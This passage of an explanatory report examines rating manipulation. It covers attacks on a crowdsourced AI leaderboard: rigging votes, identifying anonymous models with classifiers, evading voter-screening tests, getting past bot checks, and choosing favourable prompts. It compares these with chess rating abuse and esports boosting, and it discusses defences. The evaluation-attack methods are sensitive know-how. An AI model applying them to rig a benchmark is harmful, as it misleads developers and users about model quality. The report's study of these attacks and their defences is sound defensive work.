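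Min and colleagues tested this on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. They used 90% of the votes as the existing record and the rest as honest votes arriving during an attack. For every battle, their program calculated which vote would most improve the target's position relative to the model just above it. With 20,000 rigged votes and perfect recognition, the targets rose by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 when the attacker voted only for the target. According to the paper's abstract, hundreds of votes can improve a rank, but the larger gains took thousands.

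Further tests started from 92nd place and made the attack harder in different ways. The ranges cover two versions of the method, one that uses past votes and one that needs only the published scores.

| Condition | Places gained by voting only for the target | Places gained by rigging every battle |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 honest votes arrive | 5 | 9 to 10 |
| 100,000 honest votes arrive | 4 | 8 to 10 |
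| Attacker can't identify the models in half of the battles | 2 | 4 to 6 |
| Target never appears | 0 | 5 to 6 |

The last row means that an arena can't protect a model's rank by keeping that model away from a suspicious voter.

A smaller test with 25 models and about 23,000 votes used a real classifier to identify the models instead of assuming that the attacker could recognise them all. Four targets rose by about five places on average when the attacker had the voting record, but by less than three with only the published scores. Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, which may make both rigging and auditing harder. The targets still rose by about four places after the ranking was corrected for answer length.

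Cho and Kim tried a simpler strategy on about 140,000 battles that the arena released in July 2025. Their attacker tried to move OpenAI's o3 from fifth place to first by voting for it and against the three models at the top. This took 22,200 prompts, compared with 45,800 when the attacker voted only for o3. The attacker also cast more votes, 3,066 instead of 1,618, so the attack was quicker but left more evidence.

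Cho and Kim's better detector contributed almost nothing to that saving, since the same strategy also took 22,200 prompts with the word-count method. The detector mattered more for a weak model that had to climb much further. Moving Llama 4 Scout from 45th place to first took 64,700 prompts with the new detector and 85,200 with word counts.

### The influence of a few votes

Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that reversing three of 57,477 votes could change which model ranked first, but an outside attacker can only add votes. Adding nine votes had the same effect if the attacker could choose which two models met and which one won. Nobody has that choice in an anonymous battle, so nine is a minimum, and a real attacker would very likely need more.

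Reversing one vote, or adding two, swapped two neighbouring models around 22nd place in the same dataset. Putting the lower model ahead by more than both confidence intervals took 12 reversed votes or 26 added ones. These numbers are still small, but an attacker would again need to pick exactly the right votes.

### Careless votes

Some voters may click without reading. Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of about 55,000 votes with random ones and tracked the ranks of three models. Llama 2 13B rose from 39th to 34th place, Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama 2 7B stayed 21st. When they instead gave 10% of the votes to each model under test, all three rose, with Llama 2 13B reaching 28th.

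Careless votes are much less harmful than rigged ones in the long run. If a model wins 70% of its battles and a tenth of the votes become random, its expected win rate falls to 68%. If carelessness affects all models equally, every model's win rate moves towards 50%, which shrinks the gaps between models but shouldn't change their order. The five-place shifts were probably mostly luck, since the three models together appeared in less than 10% of the data. More votes would reduce the effect of luck but wouldn't remove a steady bias towards one model.

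Careless voters are hard to tell from voters with unusual taste. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to open questions such as how to improve education. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, yet their agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to weak. An arena that removed everyone who disagreed with the majority would lose many conscientious voters.

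### Choosing prompts that suit a model

A supporter can also help a model while voting honestly. In strategic prompting, they choose prompts on which the model does unusually well, then vote for whichever answer they prefer. They don't need to know which model wrote which answer.

Suppose a model wins 45% of its battles overall but 70% of those in Hungarian. If its supporters submit enough Hungarian prompts to make up a tenth of its battles, its win rate rises to 47.5%, a gain of about 17 Elo points against average opponents. Ordinary changes in who uses the site, such as the growth in Russian prompts, can have the same effect.

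Fleisig and colleagues tested this on the same votes they used to test strategic nomination. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest and added up to 10,000 copies of real battles in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Some ranks began to change after only 500 added battles.

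Luck probably inflated these gains, as it did the gains from strategic nomination. The researchers considered every language with at least 20 battles, and a win rate based on 20 battles is typically off by about 11 percentage points. They also found that models with fewer battles in their best language tended to gain more, which is what luck would produce. When they grouped prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematics instead of by language, the largest gain was still 14 places.

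The researchers also combined the two methods, adding ten copies of a helpful third model before the favourable prompts. One model rose 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten. Rigging votes alone moved 23 models by more than ten places, although the largest gain was 20.

The 45-place attack involved no dishonest votes, so screening voters would not have stopped it. An attacker would have needed to enter ten models and submit thousands of prompts. A developer with a large product range and many fans comes closest to being able to do both, and might unintentionally produce a weaker version of the effect.

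### From old data to the live ranking

All the large gains come from simulations on public samples, some of them years old. Arena's text ranking now has over 5 million votes, about 50 times as many as the dataset Fleisig and colleagues used. When they varied their dataset from a quarter to double its original size, manipulating the same share of votes moved models by about the same number of places. The number of votes an attacker needs therefore grows roughly in proportion to the total. The largest attack in their study added 10,000 votes or prompts, which would be equivalent to about 500,000 at Arena's current size.

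But an attacker can move one model without influencing the whole ranking. If 5 million votes are spread evenly over 300 models, each has taken part in about 33,000 battles. By the approximation above, raising one model's score by 5 points would take about 470 rigged wins, which would require about 70,000 prompts if the model appeared at the normal rate. A new model with 2,000 votes would need only 29 rigged wins and about 4,300 prompts for the same gain. Arena's smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the old samples, so the simulations apply better to them than to the text ranking.

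Zhao and colleagues ran the main live test in October 2024. Their program submitted 100 prompts and votes and got past both of the site's bot checks. They had it vote for a tie every time to avoid contaminating the data, although ties also count in the ranking. The experiment showed that an automated voter could vote on the site, but not that it could cast thousands of votes for one model unnoticed.

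### Bot checks and logins

Huang and colleagues estimated the cost of an attack by adding up three parts:

(number of accounts × cost per account) + (number of prompts × cost per prompt) + cost of the detector

Their own detector cost $440. Without any defences, an attacker needs only one account and pays almost nothing to submit a prompt, so the detector is nearly the entire cost of an attack.

Requiring a login makes each account more expensive for an attacker, and limiting how often each account can take part means the attacker needs more accounts. If an attack takes 45,000 prompts, each account can submit 50, and a verified account costs $2, the attacker needs 900 accounts and the total cost rises to $2,240. A lab or a serious gambler could easily afford this. Logins could also put off honest users or change what they are willing to ask.

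A rule against repeated prompts adds the most to an attacker's costs if the attacker has to train a new detector for every prompt. At about $2.20 each, detectors for the 45,000 prompts would cost another $99,000. Arena already has a filter for repeated prompts. But Min and colleagues found that a classifier trained once on 25 models identified the right one 79% of the time on prompts it hadn't seen before. It also recognised most of a small number of real answers from the arena. An attacker with such a classifier doesn't have to pay $2.20 per prompt, and neither does a developer that can check its own records.

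Bot checks raise an attacker's cost per prompt, since paid services that solve the checks charge for each one. The checks can't stop an organised group of real people. Huang and colleagues accept that blocking a rich attacker who hires many voters is close to impossible.

### Screening votes

An arena can also let suspicious people vote and then discard their votes. Huang and colleagues designed a test that compares each user's record with how honest users would be expected to vote. It works like this:

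1. Using past data, estimate how likely an honest user would be to cast each of the votes in the record.
2. Multiply these chances to get the probability of the whole record.
3. Simulate many honest users with the same number of votes, and flag the real user if fewer than 1% of the simulated records are as unlikely.

The test caught attackers who voted for the target and clicked at random in other battles, but it failed against those who voted in those battles for whichever model ranked higher on the public leaderboard. In Min and colleagues' version, mixing in about 20% normal votes cut the detection rate for their strongest attack to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

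At the 1% threshold, the test would also flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 honest voters, even if its model of normal voting were perfect. It would flag a larger share of honest voters in a group with unusual preferences, because it assumes that honest users broadly agree.

One response is to publish slightly incorrect scores, so that attackers who copy the public ranking also copy its errors and are easier to detect. Huang and colleagues found that larger errors caught more attackers but also put more models in the wrong places. This reduces the accuracy that the defense is meant to protect, and a difference of even one place can affect sales.

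Min and colleagues tested two simpler defences. The first suspended users who made the same choice 100 times in a row. It removed about 80% of the gain from an attacker who skipped every battle without the target model, but the attacker could avoid suspension by voting at random in some of those battles. The second discarded any vote for a model whose rating implied less than a 30% chance of winning. Rigging every battle still raised the target six or seven places, compared with nine or ten without the filter. This filter would also distort honest results. If a model wins 75% of its battles against another, the arena would discard all its losses and record a perfect score.

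Fleisig and colleagues suggest preventing users from viewing many battles without voting. This would have forced Cho and Kim's original attacker, who voted 1,618 times in 45,800 battles, to cast over 44,000 more votes, giving the arena more data for screening. Yet in Min and colleagues' simulations, attackers who voted like normal users in the other battles gained as much as those who skipped them. Forced voting could also produce more careless votes from honest users who have no preference or only want an answer.

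The more promising sign of rigging is an account whose votes consistently improve the same model's position. Fleisig and colleagues point out that honest votes on unrelated models should sometimes help that model and sometimes hurt it. This check would cover attacks on rivals, which a count of votes for the model being promoted misses. An attacker could still avoid detection by spreading rigged votes over many accounts or mixing them with honest ones.

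### Giving groups of prompts fixed weights

Strategic prompting needs a different defence from vote rigging, because the votes are honest. The arena can divide prompts into groups, a method called prompt stratification, and give each group a fixed share of the final score. If Hungarian always counts for 1% of the score, submitting thousands of extra Hungarian prompts makes the Hungarian result more precise but doesn't increase its weight.

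Fleisig and colleagues suggest weighting the groups evenly, but with 40 languages this would give Hungarian as much influence as English. A few dozen extra votes in Hungarian could then change a fortieth of every score. Weights based on how many people use each language would be safer, though someone would have to choose and update them. An attacker could also look for a narrower topic within a group, such as one kind of mathematics problem.

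Ranking models on an uncommon type of prompt also takes a lot of data. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that SQL, a language for querying databases, accounted for only 0.6% of prompts on the arena. They estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, and that collecting them would take around a million votes in total.

Frick and colleagues trained a language model on up to 1.5 million votes to predict every model's strength on a given prompt, instead of fitting a separate ranking to each group. An operator can average these predictions over any chosen mixture of prompts. Models' strengths varied widely between prompts, and a system that used the predictions to send each prompt to the model most likely to win took first place on the arena in January 2025, 25 points above the previous leader. The method wasn't designed to resist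 manipulation, and rigged votes in the training data could distort its predictions. But an arena could use it to hold the mixture of prompts constant without waiting for a million votes.

### Arena's defences and known cases of rigging

According to Huang and colleagues, the arena already had bot protection, limits on voting and a check for malicious users before their study began, and was adding logins and another bot check. Arena's October 2026 policy doesn't mention bot checks, logins or voter screening, and its FAQ sets no limit on votes, so it's unclear how many of these defences are still in use. Arena may have good reasons to keep the details secret, since an attacker could use them, but outsiders can't tell how well the defences work.

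Arena has no publicly confirmed case of vote rigging. In January 2025 it stated in Huang and colleagues' paper that it knew of no attempts. This is only weak evidence that none took place, because the best attacks imitate normal voting and most of the votes are not public. According to Backlist's *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, the maintainers of RoboArena, an arena that evaluates robots, found evidence of benchmark manipulation and changed their procedures.

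### Betting on the ranking

Prediction markets give people outside the AI companies a reason to rig votes. Struct's *will xai have the best ai model on october 31* lists $1.88 million in trading on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026. That is far more than a detector and a few hundred accounts would cost, though trading volume doesn't show how much any one person could win.

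A gambler has an easier task than a company promoting its own model, because the gambler can wait until two leaders are almost tied, bet on the one behind, and try to move it ahead briefly. If the gap is 1 point and the trailing model has 5,000 votes, about 14 rigged wins would close it. Honest votes would keep moving both scores by several points, so the gambler could improve the odds but not be sure of winning.

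Confidence intervals offer little protection here because Kalshi and Polymarket both break ties in rank by score. DeFi Rate reports that for markets closing on December 31, 2026, Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time and Polymarket at noon. Both use the text ranking without style control, so a model tuned to write long, heavily formatted answers keeps its advantage.

At least one person has claimed online to have rigged the arena's votes and profited from two prediction markets. People who replied estimated the profit at $10,000 to $15,000. Nobody appears to have confirmed the story, but that much profit is plausible for markets of this size.

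The betting sites could reduce the temptation to rig votes by settling bets on the average score over several weeks, which would force an attacker to keep a model ahead for much longer. They could also pay out only if the leader's confidence interval lay entirely above every other model's, but scores are now so close that many of those markets would end without a winner.

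## Arranged games and closed pools in chess ratings

Much of the evidence about AI arenas comes from simulations, but chess federations have dealt with real players whose ratings rose in unusual ways. In 1996, the second-highest-rated player in the United States was Claude Bloodgood, who was serving a life sentence in Virginia and played nearly all his rated games against other prisoners.

### Bloodgood's rating

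Bloodgood had been a good club player before he went to prison. Grinberg's *Killer Bloodgood* lists his US Chess Federation (USCF) ratings as 2043 in 1961 and 1873 in 1978. His next listed rating, 15 years later, was 2386, and by the end of 1996 it had reached 2712. He played 3,174 rated games in 699 prison tournaments during the 1990s. According to *Claude Frizzel Bloodgood*, a profile on Chessgames.com, he won over 91% of them.

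Outsiders could enter some of the prison tournaments. Virginia players who had faced Bloodgood there told Grinberg that he played more like a 1700 than a 2700.

A score of 91% corresponds to a lead of about 400 points over the average opponent, so he could have been a 2700 player among 2300s or a 1700 player among 1300s. Only games against outsiders could distinguish the two cases, and there were too few of them to correct the ratings. In a closed pool, a group whose members play almost entirely among themselves, the ratings can all be wrong by the same amount.

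### How newcomers add points

When two established players meet, one gains roughly what the other loses, so their games don't raise the average rating. New players do add points, because each one arrives with a provisional rating based on a few games. The USCF's basic formula was

average rating of opponents + 400 × (wins − losses) / games

The formula assumes that someone who loses every game is 400 points weaker than their opponents, so a newcomer who loses their first four games to inmates rated 1900 starts at 1500. If a beginner is much weaker than that, they keep losing, and their excess points pass to the other inmates. If ten newcomers each lose 300 points before they give up chess, they leave 3,000 points behind, or 100 for each of 30 regular players. The strongest player's rating rises too, staying about 400 points above the rest.

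The process also reinforces itself, because once the regular players average 2300, a beginner who has never won a game starts at 1900 and has even more points to lose. A newcomer could also gain points directly from a defeat. If a player with a provisional rating of 1500 after four games lost to a 2700, the loss would count as a performance of 2300 and raise the player's average to 1660.

None of this requires cheating, but cheating would make it faster. If four regulars rated 1900 deliberately lost to the newcomer, the newcomer would start at 2300 instead of 1500. With K at 32, the regulars would lose at most 128 points between them and could later win back far more.

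### Whether Bloodgood cheated

Many people believed Bloodgood had organised this. In the publisher's description of *The Tactical Grob* (Ishi Press, 2007), a reissue of his book on an unusual chess opening, the writer admits to having once accused him. The writer now thinks the games were legitimate and the rating system was at fault, and argues that such a crude trick would not have worked with so many players in the Virginia prisons. This argument is weak, because a large prison population supplies more newcomers and therefore more points. But the large population also makes an honest explanation more plausible, because ratings in the pool could have inflated without anyone arranging games.

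Bloodgood denied wrongdoing and blamed the USCF. He reportedly wrote to warn it about closed pools while his rating was still rising. Grinberg thinks Bloodgood probably manipulated the system, since he had once been the Virginia federation's rating statistician and knew how it worked. His experience shows only that he could have done so. The results alone can't settle whether he did, and few of his games survive.

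### The USCF's response

In February 1996, USCF's *Proceedings of the 0296 Policy Board Meeting* (1996) recorded growing abuse of rating floors, the limits below which a player's rating could not fall. Some organisers were holding matches and private tournaments with players already at their floors. These players could lose repeatedly without their ratings falling, while the winners still gained points. The board stopped players from gaining points this way in matches and round robins, but the federation's delegates reversed the decision in August and lowered most floors by 100 points instead.

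The federation's Ratings Committee proposed two rules for prisoners that year, according to USCF (1996). One would remove them from the lists of the top 50 players. The other would treat a prisoner's rating as if it came from a single game once the player became a regular member, so that new results would quickly replace it. Lieberman (1996), in *USCF Policy Board and Board of Delegates Meetings*, reports that the delegates barred the use of prison members' ratings for top-50 lists and invitations. The board also stopped players from gaining points for losses under the provisional formula and let the executive director revise any player's rating on the Ratings Committee's recommendation.

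These measures meant the federation did not have to prove that Bloodgood had cheated, but they also penalised honest prisoners. Bloodgood received no invitation to the US Championship, and still had a rating of 2639 when he died in 2001.

The Ratings Committee later introduced a new method for calculating provisional ratings and began awarding bonus points to players who improve quickly. To earn the bonus, a player must compete in an event of at least four rounds and face no opponent twice. Provisional ratings can still be strange. In *2700 rating on 6 games??*, members of a US Chess forum discussed a newcomer with a provisional rating near 2800 whose wins included games against players rated about 1200 and 1100. In *Ratings Committee Report*, Glickman (2026) writes that the committee has again considered changing the 2700 cap in the formula for such cases.

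### Firouzja's matches in Chartres

Top players have also chosen events for the sake of their ratings. In 2023 the International Chess Federation (FIDE) reserved a place in the Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion, for the highest-rated player on its January 2024 list who had not otherwise qualified. Earlier cycles used a player's average rating over a year, so a good final month mattered much less.

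In mid-December, the American Wesley So was rated slightly higher than Alireza Firouzja, a 20-year-old who plays for France. Firouzja's club in Chartres then arranged three two-game matches for him at short notice. His opponents were grandmasters aged 42 to 52, rated 2439, 2506 and 2546, according to *Firouzja Falls At Final Candidates Hurdle, Wins Only 5.5/6, Drops Below So* (2023). Firouzja was rated about 2750 and needed to win all six games to finish ahead of So.

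Firouzja won the first five games, some of them in odd ways. ChessBase (2023) reported that Andrei Shchekachev resigned in an equal position, apparently because he had missed a defence. Sergey Fedorchuk blundered badly in the fifth game. Wesley So hinted heavily on social media that Firouzja's opponents were losing on purpose.

Firouzja could have stopped after five wins, when he was ahead of So, but he played the sixth game. He got into a losing position against Fedorchuk and offered a draw. Fedorchuk accepted, which put Firouzja behind So again. Fedorchuk would hardly have played like this if he had agreed to lose, although this doesn't rule out an agreement with the other two opponents.

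The score itself was not suspicious. Firouzja would have gained 5.6 rating points from the matches. With K at 10, that means he scored only 0.56 points more than his rating predicted (5.5 instead of about 4.9). Nobody appears to have produced evidence that anyone threw a game.

On the first day of the matches, FIDE pointed to a clause that allows it to refuse to rate any tournament. Two days later, the president of the US federation, which So represented, asked FIDE not to rate the matches and to require 30 days' notice of future events. ChessBase noted that the organisers had not broken FIDE's rules, and the arbiter Chris Bird wrote that nobody would have objected to such an event a few months earlier. Ian Nepomniachtchi, who had lost the world championship match to Ding Liren that year, complained that FIDE had not objected in 2022 when Chinese organisers arranged games for Ding, who had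 needed more games, rather than more points, to qualify.

McGourty (2023), in *Firouzja Overtakes Wesley So To Grab Candidates Rating Spot*, quotes a more specific complaint from FIDE's president, Arkady Dvorkovich. He said the organisers had first registered the matches as a Swiss, a tournament for many players in which people with similar scores meet, and then as a double round robin for two players. If so, they had misdescribed the event to FIDE, which is more serious than choosing convenient opponents but much less serious than fixing games.

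FIDE did not rate Firouzja's matches. The Week in Chess' *15th Rouen Open 2023 (Games and Results)* (2023) reports that FIDE did rate a fourth match in the series, in which he did not play.

By then Firouzja had withdrawn from the World Rapid and Blitz Championships, for what FIDE called "personal reasons", and entered an open tournament in Rouen. He won all seven games, including one against the former world title challenger Gata Kamsky, and gained 8.3 points. He was again playing to overtake So, but the organisers had registered this tournament in early November and his club had not picked his opponents. FIDE rated the tournament, and in January it confirmed that he had qualified (FIDE, 2024).

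FIDE also lengthened the registration period from three days to 30 for events with any player rated above 2700, with some exceptions. Dvorkovich said that FIDE would not apply the new rule to earlier events, which included a tournament in Chennai. Its organisers had openly wanted to help two Indian players reach the Candidates through a separate points system, and one of the players, Gukesh Dommaraju, qualified that way.

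### The 400-point rule

In Rouen, Firouzja gained 0.8 rating points for beating a player rated 1686 and nothing for beating one rated 1858. FIDE's 400-point rule counts any rating gap above 400 points as 400, but ChessBase explained that at the time a player could benefit from the rule only once per tournament, which caused the difference. FIDE removed that limit in March 2024.

For a gap of 400 points, FIDE's table gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.92. The Elo formula gives 0.91 because it uses a different curve. With K at 10, the value for top players, the stronger player gains 10 × (1 − 0.92), or 0.8 points, for a win. The table below shows how the rule changes the stronger player's gains and losses.

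| Actual gap | Win, counted as 400 | Draw, counted as 400 | Win, full gap | Draw, full gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +0.8 | −4.2 | +0.8 | −4.2 |
| 500 | +0.8 | −4.2 | +0.4 | −4.6 |
| 600 | +0.8 | −4.2 | +0.2 | −4.8 |
| 800 | +0.8 | −4.2 | 0 | −5.0 |

Under the 400-point rule, a grandmaster who beats 45 much weaker players in a row gains 36 points, as much as a year of excellent results might bring. Players call this "farming". A single draw cancels the gain from more than five wins, but draws are rare against opponents 800 points weaker.

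FIDE explains in a consultation document that the rule exists because ratings had become too spread out and favourites regularly scored less than the table predicted. Without a cap, a grandmaster in an open tournament can gain almost nothing in the early rounds and may lose 5 points for one draw.

### Nakamura's state championships

Hikaru Nakamura, ranked second in the world, wanted to qualify for the 2026 Candidates by rating. This time FIDE used the average rating from August 2025 to January 2026 and required 40 classical games during 2025. Nakamura had played only 18 by September. He entered the Louisiana State Championship, a $3,000 event, and then the Iowa Open, and won every game.

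Hikaru Nakamura gained nine points from 11 rated games against opponents rated no higher than 2250, according to *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025). The Spectator reported that his opponents in Louisiana were rated about 800 points below him.

Nakamura was open about what he was doing. He streamed the first event as "Mickey Mouse Tournament 1" on his road to the Candidates, and Chessdom (2025) quotes him joking that he would collect every state title. He wanted the games rather than the rating points, and according to ChessBase's *Nakamura shares first place at Dulles Open*, his rating had never been in doubt.

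The Spectator found "nothing underhand" in this, since FIDE had set no standard for the opposition. Firstpost quotes the chess photographer David Llada, who did not object to Nakamura entering existing events but might have felt differently about events set up only for that purpose, such as Ding's in 2022. The difference matters because the organisers of a special event can choose opponents who will help. But strong players can also collect rating points at existing tournaments if enough weak players enter.

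FIDE changed the rule anyway, and since October 1, 2025, it has used the full rating gap for players rated 2650 or higher, about 70 people. TarjeiJS reports in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* that FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, admitted Nakamura's campaign had prompted the change. Critics said FIDE was taking points from top players.

*Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025) reports that Nakamura then scored 5.5 out of 6 in Canada and lost 3.4 rating points. If all his opponents were at least 400 points below him, he would have lost only 0.2 under the old rule. He still reached 40 games and played in the Candidates in Cyprus in March 2026.

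The new rule has two awkward effects. A player rated 2649 can still gain 0.8 points by beating an opponent rated 800 points lower, while a player rated 2650 gains nothing. The rule also applies differently to the two players in a game. When a player rated 2800 beats one rated 2000 whose K is 20, the winner gains nothing but the loser loses 1.6 points, because FIDE still counts the gap as 400 for the weaker player.

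FIDE (2024) had earlier drafted a simpler rule for rapid and blitz chess, which would leave games unrated if the gap was at least 600 points and either player was above 2600. The higher-rated player in such a game could then neither farm points by winning nor lose many by drawing.

FIDE's return to an average rating probably did more to discourage last-minute matches than the 40-game minimum did. Firouzja's 8.3-point gain in the final month would have raised a six-month average by only 1.4 points. The 40-game minimum gave Nakamura the incentive to play in Louisiana.

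### What a player's moves can show

Chess organisers can also examine the moves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international master, developed the best-known statistical method for detecting players who secretly use a chess program. In *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, the statistician Mark Glickman describes him as one of two or three people with the skills to do such work. The method has three main steps:

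1. A chess program evaluates the possible moves in each position, leaving out memorised openings and positions that are already decided.
2. A statistical model uses these evaluations and the player's rating to estimate how likely the player was to choose each move.
3. Regan adds up the estimates and compares them with how often the player chose the program's favourite move and how costly the player's mistakes were.

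Suppose the model predicts that a grandmaster will match the program's first choice in 55% of 200 positions. If the moves are independent, the standard deviation is about 3.5 percentage points. A match rate of 70% would be more than four standard deviations above the prediction, which should happen by chance about once in 100,000 times. Since thousands of people play in tournaments every week, even a result this unlikely would normally need support from other evidence, such as a hidden phone.

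Deliberate losses are much harder to identify than computer cheating, because a player who wants to lose needs only one bad move, whereas a cheat who uses a program throughout a tournament leaves evidence in hundreds. Changing one move in 30 alters the match rate by about 3 percentage points, while the standard deviation for 30 moves is about 9. The match rate also leaves out resignations, such as Shchekachev's, because they are not moves. A blunder is easy to find, but honest grandmasters also blunder, especially when they are short of time.

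The method could still help with a long record. If an inmate had played at 1800 strength against most opponents and at 1200 against Bloodgood in hundreds of games, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But fear, boredom or a bribe could produce the same difference, so investigators would need messages, payments or a confession to show why it happened.

Unlike chess officials, AI organisers can put a program back in the same position many times, with and without information that identifies its opponent. If the program plays well against an unidentified opponent but resigns when the opponent is identified as its submitter's other entry, the organisers have strong evidence of an arrangement. The test works only if they have the program and can recreate all the information it had during the original game, including files from earlier games.

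### Rules an AI arena could copy

The first lesson from Bloodgood's case is to keep the pool connected. If only 16 evenly matched games link two groups of programs, the difference between the groups' ratings has a standard error of about 87 points, however many games each group plays internally. With 400 linking games, the error falls to about 17 points. Someone who can fix the 16 games can also shift the ratings of a whole group. An arena could prevent this by making every entry play regularly against a set of reference programs run by the organisers.

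Requiring a minimum variety of opponents would also help, but counting opponents is not enough, because Bloodgood had many, most of whom probably played in the same closed pool. An arena could limit how much any one submitter's programs contribute to another's rating, and count opponents towards the minimum only if they have played enough games outside their own pool. Hidden ownership would weaken these rules, as it weakens limits on entries.

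Nakamura's case shows that a minimum number of games is not enough either. An arena that requires 40 matches should also specify how many must be against opponents of similar strength. Otherwise, submitters will fill the quota with easy matches.

Advance registration would make it harder to arrange a match just before a deadline. For AI systems, the registration should list the exact version, the opponents and the number of games, and every registered game should count. Otherwise a submitter whose program is ahead could end the match by claiming a breakdown, just as Firouzja could have stopped after five wins. Arena already stops labs from ending a public model's test early. Requiring 30 days' notice would be too slow for labs that release models every few weeks, but an arena that chooses the pairings itself needs much less notice.

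Mismatches matter less if the arena uses a Bradley-Terry fit. A win by a heavy favourite adds almost nothing to such a fit, so a program can't gain a fixed number of points from each easy win. But mismatches can still lower a rating unfairly. A program that crashes in 2% of its games can't score more than 98% against anyone, which corresponds to a lead of about 680 points. If it mostly plays opponents 800 points weaker, the fit will underrate it, much as FIDE's table set favourites' expected scores too high. An arena can largely avoid both problems by pairing programs of similar strength, as Kaggle does, and leaving extreme mismatches unrated.

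## Boosting, smurfing and win trading in esports

Chess federations rate people under their real names, but most online games rate accounts, which anyone can open for free. In about a year, the publisher Riot Games penalised 296,416 accounts for rank manipulation in the team games League of Legends and Valorant (Kicevski, 2026, *Riot Penalizes 296,416 Accounts for Rank Manipulation*).

In boosting, a strong player logs into a weaker player's account, often for money, and raises its rating. In smurfing, a strong player uses a new account, or one whose rating they deliberately lowered, to play weaker opponents. In win trading, players arrange who wins, often by taking turns losing.

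### What each practice does to ratings

Suppose a player whose true strength is 1900 opens an account that starts at 1500. In a one-on-one game with K set to 32, the account gains about 13 points per game at first, because the player wins 91% of games in which the formula gives each side a 50% chance. The account needs about 50 games against equally rated opponents to come within 50 points of 1900, and by then it has taken about 350 points from honest players.

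Boosting, by contrast, leaves an account rated above its owner's skill. If a booster raises a 1500 player's account to 1900 and hands it back, the owner then loses points in ranked matches about as fast as the smurf gained them. An owner who stops playing them keeps the inflated rating and any reward that comes with it.

Two players who take turns losing to each other gain almost nothing under plain Elo. If both start at 1500 and each wins once, they finish at about 1499 and 1501. Win trading helps a player if one of the accounts is disposable, or if other people share the losses, as they do in team games.

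Suppose three friends, A, B and C, get into the same five-against-five matches. The teams are evenly matched, so each winner gains 16 points and each loser drops 16. In every match, two of the friends play on one team, and the third plays on the other and loses on purpose.

| Match | Who loses on purpose | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 |
| 1 | C | 1516 | 1516 | 1484 |
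| 2 | B | 1532 | 1500 | 1500 |
| 3 | A | 1516 | 1516 | 1516 |

Each of the three friends gains 16 points over three matches. Their combined 48 points come from the strangers, because four of the seven strangers in each match lose and only three win.

### Valve's ban of 90,000 accounts

In September 2023 Valve, the publisher of the team game Dota 2, permanently banned 90,000 smurf accounts at once. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve bans thousands of Dota 2 smurfing accounts, threatens greater future punishments* quotes the announcement, which defines smurf accounts as second accounts that players use to avoid matches at their correct rating, or to cheat, abandon games and harass people without consequences.

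In 2023, Valve banned 90,000 Dota 2 smurf accounts and traced every one to a main account. The tracing was more important than the bans, because a free account is a small loss to its owner. Neowin's *Valve cracks down on Dota 2 smurfing, begins by banning 90,000 accounts* (2023) reports that the bans seem to have affected only the second accounts. Valve warned that main accounts could in future face penalties ranging from a lower behaviour score to a permanent ban. That December, it notified some players that they had been banned through a seasonal in-game gift containing a lump of coal.

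Valve often bans accounts in batches. Earlier in 2023 it hid a trap in the game's data that only cheating software would read, waited, and then banned more than 40,000 accounts at once. If a publisher bans each account as soon as it detects cheating, cheat makers can change one thing at a time and learn what triggers a ban. Banning in batches hides the trigger, but honest players have to put up with the cheats until the ban. The 90,000 smurf accounts had been active for months before the ban.

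Valve had also banned 40,000 players for abusing the matchmaking system in a previous wave, according to PC Invasion's *40,000 Dota 2 players have been banned for "smurfing"*. Valve does not appear to have published how many of them came back under new names.

### Riot's penalties and what it still allows

Riot began to penalise boosting in League of Legends in September 2025. Riot Games' *Account Penalties and Enforcement FAQ* (2025) sets out suspensions of 3 days for a first offence and 14 days for a second, and a permanent ban for a third. These penalties apply to the booster and the account's owner, who also lose the season's rewards and any rating they gained. The same rules cover "hitchhikers", who team up with a booster and rise in rank with them.

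Riot extended the system to Valorant in 2026. Riot Games' *Playing Fair* says that a hitchhiker can lose the rating gained even if Riot does not suspend them. Out of Games' *Riot's Vanguard Anti-Boost Hits VALORANT as 296K Accounts Punished for Rank Manipulation* reports that this includes players who did not know their teammate was boosting. This is harsh but reasonable, because a player's rating can be inaccurate even if the player did nothing wrong. Suspending such a player would require much better evidence.

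Many boosters and smurfs buy accounts that a program has played up to the level required for ranked matches. Riot Games' */dev* post on linked accounts, from autumn 2025, gives these totals for League:

| Accounts Riot banned | Number |
|---|---|
| Used in ranked matches | 400,000 |
| Played by a program, then sold | 1.5 million |
| Waiting to be sold | 2.5 million |

More than half of the banned accounts were still unsold, so sellers could replace a banned account almost immediately. The totals measure Riot's effort and are weak evidence of how much boosting remains. Riot estimated that someone other than the owner was playing on about 9% of the ranked accounts active each day in its two games, including stolen accounts.

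Riot considers about half of second accounts mostly harmless, because people use them to practise a new character, play with a regular team or avoid harassment. A player may keep any number of accounts, provided they created the accounts themselves, never shared them and never lowered their ratings on purpose. Riot also did not ban people who had bought an account years earlier and had behaved well since.

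Since November 2025, Riot has applied a penalty on one account to all the accounts it is confident belong to the same person. A year later, *Thebausffs' League of Legends Accounts Are All Temporarily Suspended* (Kicevski, 2026) reported a three-day suspension of all of a well-known streamer's accounts. Drew Levin, Riot's director of product management, said of the policy that "we will for sure lose money" (GamesRadar, *We will for sure lose money*).

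### Phones and hardware as proof of identity

Publishers can make new accounts harder to create by tying them to something a person can't copy. Valve has required a unique phone number for ranked Dota 2 since 2017. In South Korea, Riot checks each player's identity when they sign up for League of Legends.

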